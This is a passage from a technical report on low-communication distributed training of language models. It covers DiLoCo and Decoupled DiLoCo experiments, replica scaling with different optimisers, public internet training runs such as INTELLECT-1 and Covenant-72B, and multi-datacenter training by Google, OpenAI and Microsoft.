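With four replicas, DiLoCo's penalty relative to ordinary training stopped shrinking above 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues say that DiLoCo improves further on ordinary training as models grow, and their two-replica runs at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters were consistent with this, but their four-replica runs were not. The four-replica gap, calculated from the losses, was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The separate curves fitted for each number of replicas imply that four-replica DiLoCo should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters and be about 0.4% better at 10 billion, where it was in fact 0.3% worse.

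That may just be because nobody tuned the two largest models. But the fitted curves also underestimated the 10-billion-parameter model's loss by 3% to 4% under both methods, an error more than ten times the gap in question. The study is good evidence that training with four replicas takes little extra compute at 10 billion parameters (around 6% more than ordinary training). It is weak evidence about models a hundred times that size, and weaker still about large numbers of replicas. The team tried four formulas for how loss depends on model size and the number of replicas, and left open which one is right.

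#### Batch size and interval

DiLoCo also handled large batches better than ordinary training, whose loss rose quickly once the batch exceeded its best size. DiLoCo's loss changed much less, so at large enough batches even DiLoCo with eight replicas beat ordinary training. According to the fitted formulas, the best total batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is about 4.6 times as large with four replicas as in ordinary training, so each replica would process slightly more text per step than ordinary training does.

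A higher critical batch size lets a developer use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps. The study calculated training times with an idealised model rather than measuring them, and DiLoCo was faster in almost every setting, even on fast networks.

The team tried synchronisation intervals (H) from 1 to 300. H = 1 did worst, but above that, loss rose with H, though less so for larger models. They also trained some models on 4 and 16 times the usual number of tokens, as developers often do to get a small model that is cheap to run. This left the comparison between the methods essentially unchanged, even without retuning.

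### Decoupled DiLoCo: quality

The largest controlled comparisons are in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The models were lighter versions of Google's Gemma 4, trained on text and images. Unless noted otherwise, the runs used eight learners, H = 24 and a quorum of one. The scores below are averages over seven text and seven vision benchmarks, from runs without simulated failures.

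| Model | Tokens | Ordinary, text / vision | Decoupled DiLoCo, text / vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 / 38.2 | 54.4 / 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 50.6 | 64.9 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 58.7 | 69.8 / 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 56.2 | 68.0 / 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 54.9 | 67.9 / 55.1 |

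On text, the two methods are practically tied. On vision, Decoupled DiLoCo was behind in all three short dense runs, and it scored lower on all seven tests in the 5-billion-parameter run. The gap disappeared with more tokens. The team's explanation is that the method can be slightly weaker on small token budgets and catches up on larger ones, which fits the results of the runs on 1 trillion tokens or more.

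Benchmark scores, however, are less sensitive than loss to small differences in model quality. In the 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as many tokens raised the ordinary text score from 55.1 to 61.8. At that rate, a compute penalty of 1.25 would lower the score by about 0.6 points. Random variation is at least that large, since the same model with eight learners scored a full point higher on text when the researchers added simulated hardware failures. The scores therefore rule out a large penalty but are compatible with the one Charles and colleagues measured.

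The mixture-of-experts result matters because many leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, use this design. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Training includes an extra term that keeps the load even across experts, so that some don't get all the tokens while others learn nothing. Separate learners can each balance only their own load, not the combined load. The authors found it potentially surprising that this worked. A second model, with 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on 233 billion tokens, also gave comparable results. These models are still small, and load balancing could be a different problem with many more experts.

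The team also tested whether fine-tuning would reveal damage that earlier tests had missed. They applied the same light version of Gemma 4's later training to the 5-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 18.6 against 21.4 for ordinary training on a knowledge test, 35.4 against 23.8 on school mathematics, and 22.6 against 22.0 on programming. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest mostly noise. The paper also cites a contrary result from 2025, in which Acker and colleagues' version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training even before fine-tuning.

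The run on 1 trillion tokens used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Larger low-communication runs, such as the public Covenant-72B, were demonstrations without controlled comparisons.

### Simulated failures

The team tested reliability by combining real training with simulated chip failures. A program generated a schedule of failures and recoveries for a simulated cluster of up to 2.4 million chips, assuming one failure per chip per year. The researchers then trained a real model on around a thousand chips, shrinking the batch whenever the schedule listed chips as out of action. They therefore measured model quality under failures in real training but simulated goodput.

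Model quality held up well with failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips. The 5-billion-parameter model with eight learners scored 69.8 on text, the same as without failures, and 58.6 on vision. The mixture-of-experts model also lost nothing on text and less than a point on vision.

The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reported a goodput of 88% for the new method and 27% for ordinary training. The 27% is for a system that can't continue without the failed chips, so every chip waits until the fault is dealt with. The fairer comparison is with the 58% mentioned earlier, for ordinary training that carries on with the remaining chips.

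| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, cannot shrink | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary training, shrinks around failures | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight decoupled learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |

Eight learners get about 1.5 times as much useful work out of 1.2 million chips as the stronger competing method does, which would more than offset a compute penalty of 1.25 or 1.35. At 150,000 chips the advantage is only 1.1 times, and it would be smaller for a run on a few tens of thousands. This advantage therefore matters mainly to companies with enormous clusters. A group of smaller clusters would use decoupling because the links between them are slow.

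The announcement's bandwidth comparison, 198 Gbps for ordinary training and 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo, also comes from a simulation. The figures are the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time while training the 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps and outer gradients rounded to 4 bits. With five-second steps, they fall to 40 and 0.17 Gbps. In a separate test on a 2-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit rounding raised the loss by only 0.09%.

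### Mixed and borrowed chips

The grace-window test described earlier trained a 2-billion-parameter model on real chips of two generations, with four learners on each. The slowest learner trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and the grace window, goodput rose to 100%, the text score stayed about the same, and the vision score fell from 37.6 to 37.0. Without the grace window, the vision score fell to 25.7. All of these runs used versions of DiLoCo, so the test shows that mixing chips does little harm to DiLoCo, but it doesn't compare the result with ordinary training. The model also trained on only 26 billion tokens.

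Another experiment simulated a data centre with idle chips at night. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent learners, plus up to twelve more for half of the total computation. The extra learners were meant to shorten training, since total computation stayed the same.

- With twice the learners during the busy half, the run took 75% as long. With four times as many, it took 62% as long.
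- Ordinary training given the same extra chips took 102% and 80% as long. When the extra capacity was only 25% or 50%, it took 7% to 9% *longer* than with no extra chips at all, because of the time lost in bringing them in and the slower exchanges between sites.
- Text scores barely moved, and the loss in the most extreme DiLoCo case was 0.23% higher.

The DiLoCo times exactly match a calculation that assumes extra learners join without delay. That assumption is plausible, since new learners catch up in the background, but it makes the times a best case. An operator using real borrowed chips and network links would probably take somewhat longer.

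### Four regions of the United States

One experiment did put the learners far apart. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the links between them carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide.

The run went about as fast as the same run with all eight learners in one data centre, because the learners never had to wait for the exchange of data. At 16 bits per number, a full gradient for 12 billion parameters is 192 billion bits, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. One of 24 equal fragments is 8 billion bits and takes 1.6 seconds. Recordings of the chips' activity showed that the exchange fitted within a single computing step.

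The announcement says that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation methods, but this compares it with ordinary data-parallel training over the same slow links. The paper gives a range of 10 to 20 times and more, and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a large project would arrange for enough bandwidth in advance. The method lost almost no speed when the learners were spread out, but it was not 20 times faster than ordinary training in one place.

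This is the paper's most relevant test for anyone thinking of pooling distant clusters, and it is convincing on speed. However, one company ran it on its own chips with its own software. The published results for this run are about speed, so the evidence on quality comes from the other experiments.

### Many replicas

Combining a country's many medium-sized clusters would take more than eight replicas. Two papers from 2026 tested 96 and 128 replicas, though with small models, and both found substantial losses in quality.

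In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with H = 30 and up to 128 replicas. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% higher than that of ordinary training. The gap grew to 11% with 64 replicas and 16.5% with 128. It was smaller for a 512-million-parameter model, at 8.7% with 64 replicas.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, investigated why, and tested other inner optimisers besides AdamW. These are their losses for a 512-million-parameter model trained on about 10 billion tokens, again with H = 30:

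| Inner optimiser | Ordinary training | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas | Increase at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 2% |

With eight AdamW replicas, the loss is 1.7% higher than with ordinary training. Separate experiments by Horoi and colleagues found a 1.6% increase at the same model size, and those by Charles and colleagues found a 1.7% increase at 550 million parameters.

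With more replicas, the AdamW penalty becomes too large to be practical. With 64 replicas, the loss was 2.881, almost the same as the 2.880 that a 178-million-parameter model reached in ordinary training with about an eighth of the computation.

Belilovsky and colleagues found that most of the drop in quality comes from how AdamW handles noisy gradients, rather than from drift between the replicas. Averaging the weights after every step is equivalent to ordinary training with plain SGD, but not with AdamW, which scales each number in the gradient by an estimate of its usual size. When 64 replicas share a fixed batch, each sees only a sixty-fourth of it, so its gradient is very noisy, and AdamW scales that gradient before anything is averaged. The researchers isolated this effect by having replicas of the 178-million-parameter model average their weights after every step, which leaves no time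 for drift. The loss with 64 replicas was 3.157, compared with 2.880 for ordinary training and 3.208 for DiLoCo with H = 30.

If this is right, synchronising more often would help little, and the remedy is a different optimiser. SOAP and SPlus rotate the gradient into roughly independent directions before scaling it. This spreads the noise evenly, so no single direction ends up with a large error in the average. SPlus then keeps only the sign of each number, so it doesn't have to estimate sizes from small, noisy batches. With 96 replicas, SPlus reached a loss 0.6% above that of ordinary training with AdamW. Ordinary training with SOAP is a fairer baseline because it gave the best results, and the gap to it is 3.9%. Interpolating between SOAP's results for the two model sizes gives a compute penalty of about 2.4.

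Horoi and colleagues instead changed the outer step. Their method, IsoLoCo, splits the average outer gradient of each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. Most of the benefit came from weakening the few strongest directions. With 128 replicas, the method reduced the excess loss over ordinary training from 16.5% to 9.7%. The improvement shrank at longer intervals. With eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's at H = 30 but only 0.6% lower at H = 240. The gain may also depend on the setup, since the merging technique behind IsoLoCo did worse than the Decoupled DiLoCo team's own averaging when they tried it.

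*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified DiLoCo with SGD as both the inner and outer optimizer, splitting a fixed total batch among more workers adds noise if the learning rates stay the same. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 to 16 learners left the text score of a 2-billion-parameter model unchanged but lowered its vision score from 37.6 to 33.6. The authors expect this drop to shrink with larger models and more tokens. Long intervals between synchronisations can also reduce quality at small scale. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 to 28.2 when eight DiLoCo replicas synchronised every 1,000 steps instead of every 100.

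The results for 96 and 128 replicas are probably too pessimistic for a large run. With 96 replicas sharing a batch of 2 million tokens, each had about 21,000 tokens per step, or ten passages of text. Epoch AI projects a batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a far larger model, which would give each of 96 replicas 11 million tokens and a much less noisy gradient. The increase in loss with 64 replicas also shrank as models grew from 178 million to 512 million parameters, from 11% to 9% for AdamW and from 3.1% to 1.4% for SPlus. But neither paper tested more than eight replicas on a model larger than 512 million parameters, so any estimate of the increase in loss for dozens of clusters training a frontier-sized model has to be extrapolated across several orders of magnitude.

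## Public training runs over the internet

Since late 2024, several start-ups have trained language models over the internet on machines that outside contributors supplied. The largest of these runs used about 16 times as much computation as the biggest controlled experiment described above, and the machines really were far apart. But most of the teams had no matching single-cluster run to compare against, so the results are more informative about the engineering than about the compute penalty.

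### INTELLECT-1

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. The training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 contributors, including the AI companies Hugging Face and Hyperbolic and some people under pseudonyms. Each contributed at least one server with eight H100 chips, far more than people typically have at home. The run began with four servers and peaked at 14, or 112 chips, across five countries in North America, Europe and Asia.

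Every server trained a full copy of the model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 100 steps and sending 8 bits per number. This cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step. A hundred steps took 38 minutes, and the exchange that followed took longer when the servers were further apart.

| Location of servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
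| United States only | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83% |

In a ring of 14 servers, each link carries about 150 billion bits per exchange, so a 469-second exchange averages only 0.3 Gbps per link. The slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, and some connections slowed down for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

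Servers could join or leave during the run. Each one sent a signal every two seconds, and the others dropped it after six seconds of silence. If a server vanished during an exchange, the rest repeated the exchange without it. A new server first had to copy the current model from another, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and the whole run paused meanwhile. The team had tried letting the other servers continue training during the copy, but the new servers' loss then rose briefly. Since new servers arrived only every few days, the pauses added little delay. Losing four of twelve servers at once disrupted training enough that the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

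INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as older models of its size, or slightly worse. The most useful comparison is with Meta's first LLaMA models, from early 2023, which were trained on the same number of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5, between the LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (35.1) and the one with 13 billion (46.9). On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.3, below both LLaMAs (78.2 and 81.1). Some of the gap may come from differences in the training texts.

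A commenter in the forum thread *INTELLECT-1 Release* noted that the run had no baseline and so can't show how efficiency changes with scale. The nearest substitute is Prime Intellect's earlier OpenDiLoCo experiment, whose largest model needed 20% more compute on four nodes than in a single cluster to reach the same quality. INTELLECT-1 was also a small run. At the speed the chips reached between exchanges, 112 H100s in one building could have finished the training in about two weeks.

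### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the company Covenant AI released a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Covenant let anyone join without approval, whereas Prime Intellect had chosen its contributors. Covenant organised the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. At least 70 participants took part at some point. Each round merged up to 20 contributions, with an average of 16.9.

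BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as miners on home internet connections. That is hard to believe, since each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*.

The links were probably better than home connections too. Covenant used SparseLoCo with an interval of 30 steps. Each replica sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 14 bits for each number and its position. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than sending every number in 32 bits, so each message was about 2 GB. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. *Covenant-72B* gives the link limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But at that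 speed, downloading the 19 other messages would take ten minutes. If the unit should be megabytes, the downloads would take about 75 seconds, close to the 70-second average. The peers would then have had download speeds of about 4 Gbps, which is ordinary for a data centre.

#### Checking strangers' work

When anyone can join a training run, some contributors may be careless or dishonest. A participant could submit random numbers to collect the payment, or copy someone else's work. Covenant's checking system, Gauntlet, used a validator, a program that scored submissions. The validator first ran quick checks on every participant, such as whether their replica was in sync with the shared model. For a sample of participants, it then applied the submitted update and measured whether the model's loss fell on a small batch of text.

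Each participant had to train on assigned text, which gave the validator a way to check for copying. An honest update should help most on that text, so a participant whose update helped more on other text received a negative score. The validator kept a running ranking so that one lucky or unlucky test had little effect, and it chose the best submissions for each round. The system then rescaled the updates so that no participant could dominate the average with an unusually large one.

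On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and about 30% of submissions went unused. Some had failed the checks, while others were spares, because Covenant kept more participants than it needed so that it could replace dropouts quickly. The main test measures only loss, so someone who trained honestly but also planted a hidden behaviour in the model could probably pass it.

#### Results

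The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained on ordinary clusters. The Covenant team ran all the tests itself and gave the models no worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower than the one above.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | internet | internet | internet | one cluster | one cluster |
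| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches K2, which used slightly more computation, and is close to LLaMA-2-70B on two of the four tests with little more than half the computation. These results are less impressive because the cluster-trained models are older. Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and K2 dates from 2024. Developers have since learned to select much better training text, and Covenant used some of it, including a final phase in which about a quarter of the data was instructions. Better data could easily hide a 1.5- or 2-fold loss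 in compute efficiency, and the Covenant team acknowledges that the comparisons aren't fully controlled. After fine-tuning, Covenant's chat version beat K2's on competition mathematics (26.3 to 19.1) but lost on school mathematics (63.9 to 79.0).

Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Still, the run shows that a 72-billion-parameter model can learn properly under this much compression.

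### Consilience and Pluralis-8B

In 2025, the company Nous Research used DeMo to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 trillion tokens with approved participants. The run was completed, but the model performed poorly. It scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and did worse than INTELLECT-1 on every test in the Covenant comparison despite using almost five times as much computation. Without a matching run in one cluster, it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the method and how much to the data or settings. Nous, whose training network is called Psyche, described the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as a milestone for "provability" and announced that it would now concentrate on performance.

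Pluralis-8B comes closest to the popular idea of volunteers with gaming computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026, using about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The team divided the model into seven pipeline stages and compressed the traffic between them 100-fold with the subspace method described earlier. Machines at the same stage averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps. Contributors brought 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and connections as slow as 200 Mbps were enough. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

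The run produced 63% as many tokens per unit of rated chip power as an ordinary H100 cluster, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same speed. Pluralis also trained a reference model in one cluster, with the same compression, for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the reference model's loss was only slightly lower. This is good evidence that unreliable machines did little harm to training, but it doesn't show the effect of compression, because both models used it.

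Volunteers did less of the work than one would expect from the number of machines. Pluralis admitted at most 60 volunteers at a time, and about two-thirds of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests to join never got in. Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the computing power, and it kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were about as powerful as its first-stage machines, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total computing power. It also handled trust differently from Covenant. A central server checked that newcomers had adequate hardware and were running unmodified software, then gave them an identity that it could withdraw.

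### Since Covenant-72B

No public training run over the internet since March 2026 seems to have used more computation than Covenant-72B. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over who really controlled the network, and the remaining participants announced a May run to train a model with 1 trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz.

In June they began a quite different project, described in Dendrite Holdings' model description, *Teutonic-I 10B*. For 70 days, rival participants tried to improve one model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each trained alone, by any method, and a new version replaced the current one only if it predicted text better by a statistically clear margin. This happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. The winning model beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven benchmarks, but the description doesn't name the training data or report any check for leaked test questions.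 The project isn't low-communication training, because the participants took turns instead of working on the model together. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a successor with 110 billion parameters had only random starting weights in August.

Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, had more parameters than Covenant-72B but received hardly any training. It ran on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, connected as a 16-stage pipeline with three machines per stage. Cruz reports that it trained at about 65% of the speed of a normal cluster, not counting pauses to merge weights. The team stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. In September, Pluralis followed its 8-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one, trained on only 62 billion tokens. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* calls this run a systems test.

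The two other pioneers have moved towards different work. Nous has used Psyche to fine-tune existing models, including the 36-billion-parameter model described in Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning and, by October 2026, was selling training on chips it manages itself, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*.

### How far behind the frontier

The last column compares each run with Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

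| Run | Date | FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 3 × 10²² | 16,000 |
| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 5 × 10²¹ | 100,000 |

In its December 2025 review of internet training, Epoch AI also put the gap at about 1,000 times. It has probably widened since. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they are now around ten times larger than Grok 4's, while the record for internet training hasn't been broken since March. That would make the gap about 10,000 times.

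The networks are even further behind the biggest sites. Epoch AI put Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 300 times less than a leading data centre. That figure looks about ten times too high. The batch sizes and round times in *Covenant-72B* imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI's estimate of how much the networks could still grow makes sense only if they started near 10¹⁷. At 7 × 10¹⁶, the network was more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre in Epoch AI's comparison. Colossus 2, running at 30% of its peak speed, could repeat all of Covenant-72B's training in nine minutes.

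#### Growth

Internet training looked like a serious competitor because of how fast it had grown. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, compared with five times a year for leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

The first trend hasn't held recently. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the record grew eightfold in 16 months, which is just under five times a year and no faster than the frontier. Growth of 20 times a year from INTELLECT-1 would have produced a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by now, about 60 times larger than Covenant-72B. These are only a few data points, and one well-funded project could change the trend. But the earlier growth is a poor basis for forecasting, because much of it came from a tiny starting point.

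#### Where the chips would come from

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the obstacle to larger runs. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's links could have supported a run 64 times larger with 4-bit numbers and sparse messages, and that overlapping communication with computation would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would allow the same links to support a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4's training used.

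Its doubt is about chips. Companies that can afford frontier training build their own data centres, which are more efficient, so internet training is left to small companies and volunteers. Epoch AI used two earlier networks to judge how much these could gather:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days, that would be enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4.
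- Bitcoin's miners have equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI concluded that internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and their runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. It expected this room for growth to last three to six years. If runs grew 20-fold a year, though, they would use it up in one to three years, well before they caught up with the frontier.

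Folding@home and Bitcoin are both generous comparisons for public training. Folding@home gives each computer a separate piece of work, so a volunteer with a slow connection is still useful. Bitcoin pays its miners automatically, and their specialised chips can't train models, so it only shows how much money such a network can attract.

Enough money could prove the forecast wrong, because there is no physical shortage of chips. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. A run the size of Grok 4's needs at least 36,000 of them for nine months, or 0.2% of the total. At the B200 rental price above, that would cost about $650 million, and more with a compute penalty. Someone with that much to spend would normally rent one large cluster and get a better model.

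A network therefore has an advantage only if its chips are much cheaper. Cruz hopes to use capacity that cloud companies can take back at short notice, which he says costs up to 90% less. Pluralis is working on how to reward contributors. No contributor to its network holds the whole model, so together they could charge for its use, as Bitcoin's miners earn coins. If either idea works at scale, Epoch AI's forecast could turn out too low. So far, nobody has financed even a hundredth of a frontier-scale run this way.

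### Volunteers' problems and a state's

A state that wants to combine commercial clusters can reuse most of this engineering. The public runs have shown that replicas on different continents can train one model over links of a few Gbps or less, and that the software can handle slow connections and participants joining or leaving during a run.

Most of what kept the runs small wouldn't limit a state. Covenant's network averaged about 135 B200 chips, roughly 300 H100-equivalents, while each of the four clusters in the first section's example had 9,000. A state also knows who owns its clusters and can inspect them and penalise cheating, so it doesn't need to pay anonymous participants to join or discard a large share of their work. It would still have to check for faulty chips and sabotage, but only among a few known operators.

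Speed is a harder problem for a state, because its clusters would be much faster than the volunteers' machines. Each Covenant replica was typically a single server that computed for 20 minutes between exchanges. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents would finish the same work in about one second, then wait 70 seconds for the exchange. To keep its chips busy, a state would have to give each cluster far more text per round, through bigger batches and longer intervals between exchanges, and connect the clusters with faster links.

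## Training across companies' own distant sites

The largest AI companies already have clusters of many thousands of chips with fast private cables between them, which the public runs lacked. Google and OpenAI have both trained leading models across more than one data centre. Google used ordinary synchronised training, and OpenAI hasn't published its method. Low-communication methods have so far appeared only in smaller runs.

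A company that reports training a model in several data centres may not have trained it over long distances, because a "data centre" can be a single building on a campus. Companies also announce networks that could carry a training run well before anyone trains a model over them.

### Models trained in several data centres

Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPU chips in multiple data centres, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. TPUs come in pods, groups of several thousand chips on one very fast network. Google split the model among the chips within each pod and used data parallelism between pods. The connections between data centres were fast enough for all the pods to synchronise at every step.

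Google's Gemini Team (2025) explained in *Gemini 2.5* that the model's training followed the same pattern, with pods of 8,960 chips. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Previously, each interruption could halt training for 10 minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. In this run, the system instead dropped the affected group of chips, lost only tens of seconds, and continued at about 97% of full speed until the group recovered. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or steps that engineers later undid while debugging the model, so useful steps took up about 89% of the time.

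In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) compare the 93% with a similar figure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale. The Gemini Team attributed about half of the lost time to reconfiguring the system and the other half to rare cases in which reconfiguring failed, so distance probably didn't cause the drop. However, a step that took longer because of a slow link may still have counted as computing, so we can't tell from these figures how much the links slowed training.

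Google hasn't published how far apart the data centres were. Epoch AI suspects that the run used 2 to 20 pods in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all in New Albany, Ohio. That location is plausible, since SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes New Albany as one of Google's largest future clusters. The pod estimate could be too low, because Epoch AI assumed that Google trained in 8-bit arithmetic. The chips are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a 16-bit run would have needed twice as many pods.

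OpenAI used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said in a video that the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster", according to the transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* confirms that the clusters belonged to Microsoft.

They were probably close together. Later that year Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, argued in remarks published in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that companies needed to be able to train across several regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". He is unlikely to have said that if OpenAI had just trained a flagship model across distant Microsoft sites.

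The clearest example of ordinary training over a long distance is a test by Nvidia. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, the company tried data parallelism between two data centres 1,000 km apart, using a model with 340 billion parameters.

### Linked sites and announced networks

Microsoft has built two distant sites specifically for training. Its Fairwater data centre near Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Dedicated fibre connects it to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft put 120,000 miles of fibre into the network, some new and some acquired years earlier.

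The company has ordinary training in mind, since Russinovich describes all the chips updating the model at the same time. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said the network can carry up to 400 terabits per second (400,000 Gbps), in a statement reproduced in *multicluster training*. Two sites using all of that capacity could exchange gradients for a model with 1 trillion parameters in 0.04 seconds. But Microsoft also wants the sites to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At 100 trillion, one exchange would take 4 seconds, nearly as long as a whole step in the 10-gigawatt run described below.

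Microsoft hasn't named any model that it or OpenAI has trained across both sites. Its managers talk about a network of sites working on one job, and the company promised in its announcement to shorten jobs from several months to weeks, but these statements describe the network's intended use. A fast link is also useful without a shared training run, for instance to move data or to run different stages of a model's development at different sites.

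In April 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) presented Google's Virgo network, which can connect 134,000 of the company's newest training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. A million chips would need at least eight such data centres. For Nvidia chips, the limits are 80,000 in one data centre and 960,000 across sites. A month later, Koley and Singh (2026) wrote in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks for the AI era* that training speed would grow almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to a million. Neither announcement gives the distance between sites or reports a training run on a million chips.

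### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run

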